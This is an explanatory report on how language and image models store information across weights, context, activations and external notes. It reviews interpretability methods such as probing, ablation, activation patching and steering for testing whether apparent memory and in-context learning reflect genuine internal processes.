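# Apparent memory and untrained abilities in generative AI models: do they reflect genuine internal processes?

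## Weights, activations and context: where a model can hold information

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images or video after training on very large collections of such material. Language models, which produce text, are the best studied. They repeat details from many pages earlier in a conversation, take on a new task after a handful of examples, and show abilities that no developer set out to give them. From outside, this resembles memory and learning. To identify what inside the model corresponds to this behavior, if anything does, we first need to know where a model can hold information.

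In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave language models short word lists in a made-up language. One list has fourteen lines, including "small berb = berb-ek", "many pliv = pliv-dor" and "small one kraix = kraix-ek-lu", and then stops at "small many glev =". None of the fourteen lines combines *small* with *many*, but a reader can work out that *small* adds -ek and *many* adds -dor, so the answer is glev-ek-dor. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote the correct form on 93% of such lists. The researchers drew new words, endings and pairings for every list, so nothing from training could contain the answer. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, also did not change while it read the list.

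Other models did something simpler and reused the ending of the nearest example. Pythia-12B, which is older and larger, did this on 47% of the lists, writing the equivalent of glev-ek-lu, and wrote the correct form on only 3%. About a third of the 17 models in the study preferred the copied answer.

### Training on the next token

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words such as *un*, *der* and *stand*. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. Most current models build up that probability one token at a time:

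p(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

Each factor is the probability of the next token given everything before it. A model that can compute these factors can also write, because the software can pick a likely next token, append it to the text and run the model again.

The weights start out as random numbers. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of real text, checks what probability the model gave to each token that came next, and adjusts all the weights slightly to raise that probability. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights that trained on 300 billion tokens. Programmers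 choose the layout of the network and the training procedure, but nobody writes grammar or facts into the weights by hand. The finished model's abilities are "discovered, not designed", as an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts it.

### One sentence through a transformer

Most language models use an architecture called the transformer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how two transformers, GPT-2 and GPT-J, correctly complete sentences like "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

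The model cuts the sentence into tokens and looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. In GPT-3 the vector has 12,288 numbers. A stack of layers (96 in GPT-3) then revises the vector at every position. Leaving out some minor terms, the vector x at position i after layer ℓ is

x_i(ℓ) = x_i(ℓ−1) + a_i(ℓ) + m_i(ℓ)

where a comes from the layer's attention heads and m from its feed-forward part. Layers only ever add. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Whatever one layer writes there remains for later layers to read, unless another layer cancels it by adding its negative. The vectors in the stream, and all the other temporary numbers that the model computes on the way, are its activations.

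Attention heads move information from one position to another, and they are the only part of the model that does. A head turns the vector at each position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position with the key at every position up to and including that one, which gives each position a score. It converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and then adds up the values in those proportions:

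share of position j = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d), output at i = Σ_j (share of j) · v_j

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and softmax turns scores into shares. Each position contributes its value, in an amount set by its key. The feed-forward part processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into one score for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2 and GPT-J), and softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

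Geva and colleagues found that, in sentences like the one about Beats Music, the feed-forward parts of the early layers add information about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. When the researchers translated such vectors into words, the one for "Iron Man" in GPT-2 gave *Marvel*, *Avenger*, *armor* and *Stark*. Information about the relation ("is owned by") then moves to the last position, and attention heads in the upper layers extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. When the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the effect occurring in earlier layers. The extraction step appeared in about 70% of predictions. The study covered only questions that the two models answered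 correctly, and both models are small and old by now, so its account of successful recall may not apply to newer ones.

"Apple" does not appear in that sentence, so it must come from the weights. In the made-up language, the weights can supply only the general skill, so the model has to get the endings from the list.

### Activation space and directions

A vector of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. A vector of 12,288 numbers is also a point, in a space that nobody can draw but where the same geometry applies. When the numbers are a model's activations, this space is called activation space.

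In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) built a model with one layer, one attention head and vectors of only two numbers, which can be drawn as points on a plane. Its vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign, and its task is to follow every plus sign with the most recent even number, so that "5 3 8 7 +" continues with "8". After training, the even numbers are spread out at the top of the plane, the odd numbers are bunched together in the centre, and the plus sign is far from both. The task never requires the model to tell one odd number from another, which would explain the bunching. The query of the plus sign is close to the keys of the even numbers, and a positional component gives the most recent one the most attention. The head then adds that number's value to the vector of the plus sign, which in the example moves the point into the region where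 the output layer predicts "8". The share of wrong answers after a plus sign fell from about 90% to nearly zero.

The categories in this toy model are regions, but in larger models researchers more often look for directions. For example, toy vectors of three numbers could represent king as (3, 1, 2), queen as (3, −1, 2), man as (1, 1, 0) and woman as (1, −1, 0). King minus queen and man minus woman are both (0, 2, 0), so adding (0, −2, 0) turns either male word into its female counterpart. King minus man and queen minus woman are both (2, 0, 2), so royalty also has a direction, though it doesn't lie along a single axis. The gender and royalty directions are perpendicular, so moving a vector along one doesn't change its position along the other.

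A transformer's layout favours such directions, though nobody assigns them in a real model. A layer reads the residual stream by taking weighted sums of its numbers and writes to it by adding a vector. If an early layer adds a certain vector whenever the text concerns a woman, any later layer can detect it with one such sum. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and the matrices with it, would not change any output, so a single number in the stream need not mean anything by itself. Only 12,288 directions in a 12,288-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but vastly more can be nearly perpendicular. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a layer's activation vector as a point that lies at varying distances along thousands of directions at once.

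Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) review the evidence for and against this picture in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. In support, researchers found a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they increased the activation along it, the model's output turned to the bridge. The evidence against the general claim includes some models that represent the days of the week on a circle. In two other models, researchers found a direction for the relation between a country and its capital but none for the relation between a company and its chief executive. Lee and colleagues conclude that "this concept is a direction" has a definite meaning only for a particular model, layer, definition of the concept and set of test data.

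### Image and video generators

Most image generators make pictures by removing noise rather than by predicting tokens in sequence. In training, a program adds random noise to pictures and adjusts the network's weights until the network can estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and runs the network many times, guided by the user's text, removing a little noise each time. Many of these networks are also transformers, but they process patches of the image (or of many video frames) instead of word tokens. Their weights also stay fixed during use, and the partly cleaned picture carries information from one run to the next, as the growing text does in a language model. Some video generators work in stretches and use the last frames of one stretch as input for the next, much as a language model uses earlier text.

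### Four places for information

When a model produces an output, the information behind it can come from four places.

| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | What training left behind, such as grammar and the owner of Beats Music | Until someone trains or edits the model again |
| Context | The text or frames that the model can read at this moment | As long as they fit; GPT-3 had room for 2,048 tokens |
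| Activations | Vectors that the model computes from the context with its weights | One run, or one session for stored keys and values |
| Outside files | Notes, documents and old conversations that a product keeps | Until the product or its user deletes them |

Surveys classify memory in models differently. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) names three kinds, held in the weights, the context window and external storage. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, group activations with weights because both are inside the model. This report separates context from activations because two models can process the same text quite differently, as Qwen3-8B and Pythia-12B did with the list.

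The stored keys and values come closest to a memory in the everyday sense. A position in the text receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so its keys and values stay the same as the text grows. The software keeps them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. In GPT-3 they come to about 2.4 million numbers per token (96 layers, each with a key and a value of 12,288 numbers across all heads). If the software deleted the cache and ran the model on the same text again, it would get the same numbers, apart from rounding. The cache therefore adds no information to the text and the weights. It holds the text in a processed form, in which the entry for "Music" may already contain a good deal of information about the company.

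*AI Meets Brain* calls language models natively "stateless", meaning that by themselves they carry nothing over from one conversation to the next. When a chatbot greets a user with a detail from last month, the product has normally saved a note in an outside file, retrieved it and put it into the context, where the model reads it like any other text. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that this blurs the line between external and contextual memory, since a retrieved passage belongs to both. Where information is stored still matters in practice, because someone can open, correct or delete a file, while Han and colleagues rate memory inside the model as the hardest to audit or erase.

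Some systems change their weights during use, a technique called test-time training. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare holding information in the weights with holding it in the context. The researchers gave four small models 50 examples with invented words. They either left the examples in the context, trained the weights on them briefly and removed the text, or trained the weights and kept the text. With the examples in the context, all four models recalled the stated facts every time. With the examples only in the weights, recall never rose above 5%, and ten times as much training did not help the one model given it. For learning a rule, neither place was reliably better. The smallest Qwen model, for example, scored 26% from the context, 41% from the weights and 64% from both on a task that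 required comparing two numbers and then adding or subtracting them according to the result. The results show that the same examples can support different behaviour depending on where the model holds them, but they cover only one way of updating the weights, and a better one might narrow the gap in recall.

### In-context learning

What Qwen3-8B does with the made-up language is usually called in-context learning, a name that comes from the 2020 GPT-3 paper. Developers at the time normally adapted a model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples and so changing its weights. Brown and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put the examples into the context, typically 10 to 100 of them. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. In a more informal trial,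 they defined invented words and had GPT-3 use them. When told that to "farduddle" is to jump up and down really fast, it wrote about a little sister who got excited and "started doing these crazy farduddles". Larger models often benefited more from examples, and later work on emergent abilities, those absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, examined that kind of pattern.

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned a task from scratch when it read the examples or recognised one it had met in training, and they suspected that the answer varied by task. They thought nonsense words were probably new to the model, but its ability to translate had to come from training. The model might also be copying, since transformers contain induction circuits, groups of attention heads that continue a pattern by repeating what followed the same token earlier.

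Yang and colleagues established that the context controls the answer in the made-up language. They blocked attention from the answer position to the word that names the requested value, such as *many* in "small many glev". Qwen3-8B went from odds of roughly 7,000 to 1 in favour of the correct form to about 4 to 1 in favour of the copied one. The information therefore passes from the list through attention into the activations. This test doesn't show what form the information takes there, or whether that form amounts to a rule.

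The same uncertainty applies to many other behaviours of generative models. When a model seems to remember, to learn from examples or to have an ability that nobody trained, something in its activations may match what the model seems to be doing and produce the output. Alternatively, the behaviour may be explained by copying, by rules of thumb stored in the weights, or by how researchers measured it.

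## What would count as a genuine internal process

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

When Qwen3-8B writes the correct glev-ek-dor, the answer may come from a rule that the model extracted from the list, or from a much cruder process that gives the same output. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described how crude such a process could be in principle. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour on any topic. Its programmers have listed in advance every possible conversation of that length in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a person types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a conversation from its list that begins with A and types the second sentence, B. When the person answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence, and so on.

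The machine would reply sensibly in any conversation, but it only looks up its replies. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in the conversation belongs to the programmers. If he is right, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He accepted that a system could be intelligent without working as people do, as Martians with a quite different psychology could be.

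Block argued that his table only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking the claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to anything. He calculated himself that the table would be too large to exist. There are roughly 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, the table needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe.

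The size objection counts for more with language models because they actually exist. GPT-3's 175 billion weights cannot hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so it cannot work just by looking up whole conversations. But Block also suggested that a much smaller table plus a "bag of tricks" might converse as well as most people do. He had in mind the tricks of a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum, which imitated a psychiatrist by searching for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it could reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" A language model could likewise combine memorised passages, text copied from the context and many rules of thumb. This would take far less space than the full table, and no one could tell from good answers alone that the model worked this way.

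### Five levels of evidence

One example is the claim that Qwen3-8B holds the rule "*many* adds -dor" in its activations after reading the word list. Five kinds of finding would support this claim, ranging from the weakest to the most demanding.

| Level | What researchers need to find | In the made-up language |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model does the task | It writes glev-ek-dor |
| Decodability | The information can be read out of the activations | A classifier finds "-dor" there before the model writes it |
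| Causal use | Changing the information changes the output to match | With activations from a list where *many* adds -lu, the model writes glev-ek-lu |
| Reuse | The same information serves other tasks | The model can also answer which ending means "many" |
| Generalisation | The process holds up on unfamiliar inputs | The model copes with more modifiers in a row than any example has |

Apart from the first row, the right-hand column describes possible tests rather than results. This report counts a process as genuine once there is evidence of causal use, meaning that the activations hold the information the behaviour seems to need and the output depends on it. Evidence of reuse and generalisation then shows how closely the process resembles what people mean by learning a rule or having a model of the world. Each verdict applies to a particular claim, because copying is also an internal process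 and can pass a causal test, even though it isn't the process that a correct new word suggests.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, provide terms for the upper levels. They call a representation deployable for a particular context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context. They call it inert if it plays no such role, as when researchers can decode it but the model does not use it. A flexibly deployable representation also works in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it. Since all three terms are relative to a context, the same activations can help a model continue a sequence but be inert when it has to answer a question about that sequence. They found roughly this pattern in open models, whose activations mirrored the layout of a grid, although the models mostly failed to use that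 layout in a further task.

Philosophers have asked a similar question about when an internal state represents something. Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three criteria for a model's activations to represent a property: they must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and they must be able to misrepresent the property. The last criterion separates representing from merely carrying information. In an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), smoke carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it.

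Harding illustrates the possibility of error with BERT, a language model from 2018. Suppose BERT marks the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can alter BERT's activations until classifiers identify the word as a noun, while changing the other information that classifiers can extract as little as possible. If BERT then gives a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the result supports the researcher's suspicion.

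*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions similar to the information and use conditions but rejects the error condition. It argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success in a particular task, so accuracy alone does not explain success or failure. Errors are useful evidence either way. For example, Pythia-12B's usual mistake in the made-up language is one we would expect from copying but not from following a rule.

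### Probing

The earlier toy vectors, such as (3, 1, 2) for king and (3, −1, 2) for queen, can illustrate the main methods. To test whether activations carry information about gender, researchers first label a set of inputs as male or female. They run the model on each input and save the activation vector from one layer and position. Without changing the model's weights, they then train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the vector, and test it on inputs left out of its training. For the toy vectors, a linear probe only needs to use the second number, which is positive for the male words and negative for the female ones.

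However, a probe has its own weights, so the probe itself may learn the task. The vector for a word usually identifies the word, so a large enough probe can memorise which words are nouns even if the model does not use that distinction. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control that gives every word in the vocabulary one of 45 grammatical tags at random and trains the same kind of probe to predict them. The model cannot have learned these random tags, so any success comes from the probe memorising them.

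Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, another language model from 2018. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the first probe and 26.0 for the second. Judged by accuracy on the real tags alone, the two probes look equally informative. On a different task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with a hidden layer scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Low selectivity does not prove that the information is absent, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers then cannot tell what the probe has exploited.

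The right control for a probe depends on which shortcut the probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B predict whether copying an activation vector from the model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

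Even a highly selective probe only establishes decodability. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations.

### Ablation

The simplest change is to remove one component or direction. Researchers run the model normally, run it again while overwriting that component or direction, and compare the outputs. If they set the second number of the toy vectors to zero, king and queen both become (3, 0, 2), and no later layer can distinguish them.

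In a real model, zero may be a very unusual activation value, so setting activations to zero can make the output collapse just because later layers receive inputs unlike those in training. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it somewhat better to replace activations with their average over many inputs, and better still to use values from a real run on a similar prompt. Harding adds a check on what kind of information the ablation damages. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Removing information about singular and plural should bring the two words closer to 50% each. If the model instead switches to "was", which is still singular, the ablation has disturbed something other than number.

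Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. In some models, when researchers remove an important attention head, backup heads that normally contribute little become active and compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so ablation would show only about 30% of it. One remedy is the opposite test, in which researchers restore the component's normal output in a run where everything else is corrupted.

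### Activation patching

Activation patching makes that test possible. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in" and they record the output.
3. In the patched run, it reads "The Colosseum is in" again, but they replace the activation of one component with the one saved from the clean run.

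If the model now answers "Paris", the component carries something that matters for the answer. To measure by how much, researchers usually take the score that the model gives to "Paris" minus the score that it gives to "Rome" in each run, and calculate

patch effect = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The effect is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75, so the patch closes three quarters of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a negative value means it moved the answer further towards "Rome". Several components might each reach 0.75 when patched separately, so an effect of 0.75 doesn't mean that a component holds three quarters of the fact.

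Researchers can also patch activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary to keep it. If a later component needs input from both A and B, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either input is enough, as with backup heads, restoring A restores the behaviour and corrupting A alone has no effect.

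A patch only traces what differs between the two prompts. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates components that deal with the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian locates those that deal with the language. The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the effect of patching feed-forward layers peaked two to five times higher when they corrupted the landmark's name with random noise than when they swapped it for another landmark. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it does not normally reach, and they recommend swaps. Even with well-chosen prompts, Heimersheim and Nanda warn, the results apply only to prompts of the kind tested, so evidence that a model causally uses a process doesn't establish that the process generalises.

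### Patching illusions

Patching a whole component is a coarse test, because one component handles many kinds of information. Researchers therefore often patch along a single direction and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that patching this way can create an effect that the model never produces by itself.

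A made-up component with two numbers shows how. The first number is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but no later layer reads it. The second would turn the answer to "Paris" if it rose, but it is 0 for both landmarks. The component therefore contributes nothing to the choice between the two cities. Replacing the whole vector (−1, 0) with (1, 0) correctly has no effect. Now let researchers patch only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, using the usual formula:

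patched vector = old vector + (p_clean − p_corrupt) · v

Here p is the vector's position along v, about 0.71 in the clean run and −0.71 in the corrupted one. The patch adds (1, 1), which gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it has in neither original run, and the model answers "Paris". From the output alone, the model seems to store the landmark along the diagonal.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case of a misleading result in a task where the model has to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it produces the desired output. They found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to hold the positions of the names, although that layer contributes next to nothing to the task. Further experiments on the mechanism confirmed that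 another direction found with the same method did hold this information. The method's own score doesn't distinguish the misleading direction from the real one.

A useful control is to patch the whole state at the same place. In the made-up component, the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, pushes the answer away from "Paris" as much as the first pushes it towards "Paris", so patching the whole state has no effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that in general, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they trained a direction to flip the model's verdict on a film review between "great" and "terrible". Patching it in just before the output moved the answer three times as far as switching the entire review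 did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that it aimed at the network's own effect instead of rewarding ever larger ones.

Tanyel and Ayvaz mention that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway explanation in the case Makelov and colleagues studied. Tanyel and Ayvaz's control does not depend on how that dispute is resolved, because whole-state patching involves no training and so cannot create an effect by optimizing for an objective.

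### Steering

In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations instead of copying values from another run. They often find this direction by averaging the activations for inputs with a property and subtracting the average for inputs without it. They then add a multiple of this difference, v, to the activations, h, while the model produces its output, giving h + αv. They check whether the output changes as expected and whether a larger α changes it more. Turning the toy vector for king into the one for queen was a simple case of steering.

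Successful steering shows that a direction can influence the output, but not that the model normally uses it. The second number in the made-up component above would make an excellent steering direction for "Paris", even though it plays no part in either run. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers can check whether ordinary inputs vary along it and whether removing that variation changes the answers. The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet is good evidence of a way to influence the model, but a test like this is needed to show whether the direction contributes to ordinary answers about the bridge. A large α can also disturb the model so badly that almost any direction changes the output. Researchers can check for this by comparing the result with the effects of random directions of the same length, as Harding suggests for interventions in general.

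### Untrained networks and unlimited mappings

Some methods find structure even in untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many directions, with only a few active at a time. Other software then tries to describe in words what each direction responds to and scores the description. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained transformers and for transformers with random weights. This may be partly because text has patterns of its own, some of which a random network preserves. Researchers can control for this by running the same analysis on a randomly initialised network and counting only what the trained one adds.

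In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) make a more general criticism of causal tests. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers look for a mapping between the algorithm's intermediate steps and the network's activations. They then change a step in both and check whether the outputs still match. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some mapping passes this test perfectly for any network and any algorithm that give the same outputs on ordinary inputs. One assumption is that every input produces a different activation vector. The vector then identifies the input, so a mapping of unlimited complexity can calculate any step of any algorithm from it. In that case, the researchers credit the network with a computation that the mapping performs.

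Experiments confirmed this. On the task with John and Mary, the non-linear mappings matched the algorithm in 100% of the interventions on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

Allowing only simple mappings, such as linear ones, avoids the problem, but a method that looks only for single directions could miss a structure like the circle of weekdays. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They found that the mapping needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, which suggests a practical control in which the trained network is compared with a random one using mappings of the same complexity.

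### Rival explanations

An apparent ability can have four explanations other than the process it suggests. One is an artefact of the method, where the structure comes from the probe, the patch or the mapping. Researchers control for this with random labels, whole-state patches and random networks.

Another possibility is a measurement artefact, in which the scoring method creates the appearance of a sudden new ability. Suppose a task has ten steps and a test gives credit only when all ten are right. A model that gets each step right half the time will pass about 0.1% of the time, and one that gets each step right 90% of the time will pass about 35% of the time. The ability then seems to appear suddenly, although the model may have improved steadily. Scoring each step separately would show any steady improvement.

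Copying and stored heuristics are harder to rule out because both are real processes that use activations. Blocking attention to the examples would stop both a model that copies and one that applies a rule. Researchers need an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results. In the made-up language, they could change the ending in the one line that a copying model would take its answer from and leave the other evidence for the rule in place. A copying model's answer should change with that line, while a model that combines evidence from the whole list should be affected much less.

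Stored heuristics are rules of thumb in the weights that give correct answers on familiar inputs without using the apparent ability, as Weizenbaum's keywords did. Invented words and unusual combinations help to expose them, because a rule of thumb tends to fail when its cue no longer predicts the right answer. But a model with enough of these rules may fail so rarely that it differs only in degree from one that uses a general rule. Researchers then learn more from which inputs cause errors than from the overall score.

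## Apparent memory: what models keep from earlier text and video

When people say a model remembers something, they may mean that it can look it up in a record, that it holds information that no record contains, or that an earlier event has permanently changed it. A chatbot that repeats the name of a user's dog from ten pages earlier needs only the record, because the name is still in its context. A chatbot that hosts a game of hangman seems to hold a word that appears nowhere in the conversation. A chatbot that asks about the dog a month later seems to have changed, but normally it is only reading a saved note.

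Researchers can test each case separately. If they replace the dog's name in the earlier text and the model gives the new name, the model took the name from the record. To look for a secret word stored outside the record, they can rerun the conversation many times from the same point, with identical text, and check whether the word stays the same. To look for a lasting change, they can start a new conversation without saved notes and check whether the change is still there.

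### Retrieval with an induction circuit

The induction circuit is a simple way to retrieve something from the context. It applies the rule "if B followed A before, predict B after A". Suppose the context is "Mira Voss met Mira", each word is one token, and the model has to predict the next one. Two attention heads in different layers do most of the work:

1. At position 2, a previous-token head in an earlier layer gives nearly all its attention to position 1, whatever token is there. It copies information about "Mira" into the vector for "Voss", which now also carries the information that "Mira" came just before.
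2. At position 4, an induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current token, "Mira". This query matches the key of any position that carries the information "Mira came just before", and here only position 2 does.
3. The induction head copies the value from position 2, which identifies "Voss", into the vector at position 4. The output layer then gives "Voss" a higher score.

If the matching position gets an attention score of 6 and the other three get 0, softmax gives the match e⁶ / (e⁶ + 3), or about 99%, of the attention. The circuit needs at least two layers because the induction head searches for information that the previous-token head has to write first.

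The rule doesn't depend on what the names mean, so it also works on invented names. If we change "Voss" to "Lind" in the context, the circuit predicts "Lind". The process is therefore genuine in the causal sense, but it is still copying and needs no information about who Mira is.

In 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues presented extensive evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in language models of many sizes, and that these heads form abruptly during training. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation for the abruptness. They studied only the first step of the induction mechanism, in a network with a single attention layer that had to output the token before each position. With 20 training sequences, the network spread its attention evenly over the context. Near 300 sequences, the copying pattern appeared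 and the error dropped sharply, and by 800 the network attended to the correct position.

With attention spread evenly over a text, a model can only use how common each token is, while the copying pattern lets it use which token follows which. In the theory, these two patterns compete, and with softmax attention the favoured pattern switches suddenly once there is enough data. When Lavie and colleagues replaced softmax with simple scaling, the copying pattern grew gradually. They measured the error on a continuous scale, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot have produced the sudden change. However, their network was far simpler than a language model. They also trained it directly on the copying task, whereas induction circuits in language models form as a by-product of predicting text.

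### Binding objects to their owners

To complete "Ann has the key, Bob has the map. Bob has the" correctly, a model has to connect the map with Bob, which researchers call binding. Copying the word that followed the last token earlier is not enough, because "the" was followed by "key" the first time and "map" the second.

According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), the prevailing view is that models do this by position, identifying Bob's group as the second and retrieving the object from that group. The paper examines how this fails as a text contains more groups, and proposes two further mechanisms. With a lexical mechanism, the model finds the group containing the word "Bob" and outputs that group's object. With a reflexive mechanism, it uses a pointer that comes from the word "map" and points back to it.

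The lexical mechanism cannot work for the reverse question, "Who has the map?" Information in these models flows only forward through the text, so the vector for "Bob" cannot contain anything about a map mentioned later.

*Mixing Mechanisms* describes each mechanism as a small causal model with one intermediate variable, so activation patching is a natural test. Suppose the first prompt is "Ann has the key, Bob has the map, Cal has the coin, Dee has the ring. What does Dee have?" The second is "Cal has the map, Ann has the ring, Dee has the key, Bob has the coin. What does Cal have?" We copy the activation that selects the answer from the second prompt into the run on the first. If it holds a group number, the model should now answer "key", the object in the first group. If it holds the name Cal, the answer should be "coin". If it holds a pointer to the map, the answer should be "map". If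 the answer is still "ring", the patched activation did not carry the information that selects the answer.

All three mechanisms use the record and produce the same answer to an easy question. They differ in what the activations hold, so a correct answer about Bob's map shows that the model retrieved something, but not how.

### A secret that nobody wrote down

A chatbot that hosts a game of twenty questions seems to remember an object that is not in the text of the conversation. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) discusses this case. The chatbot says it has an object in mind, answers yes or no to each question, and finally names something that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, which suggests that it never settled on one. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing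 It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) summarises the conclusion that such a chatbot resembles a superposition of many characters more than a single character who has made up its mind.

The way the software runs supports this argument. Kocakir and Ugurdag point out that the key-value cache adds no information beyond the text and the weights, so chance enters only through the tokens the software picks. Suppose a user tells a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE", and the model replies "DONE". Every run to this point has the same text and therefore the same activations, so no choice that differs between runs can exist yet.

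However, the instruction itself could determine the choice. The activations after "DONE" might always hold 7, and later answers might use it. This would be a real commitment, although it would be the same in every run.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested for both kinds of commitment in two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov gave each model ten numbered options and instructed it to choose one secretly and reply "DONE". When the models were later asked for their choice, their answers were spread over all ten options. If the instruction had fixed a choice, each model should have given the same answer nearly every time, so the models had at most a leaning towards some options.

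In another condition, the context included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then gave about 99.9% of their answer probability to the stated option. Shkolnikov also had software draw an option at random from the model's probabilities, then added it to the conversation. The models later favored that option in about 99% of cases. They could therefore keep a choice reliably once it was in the context.

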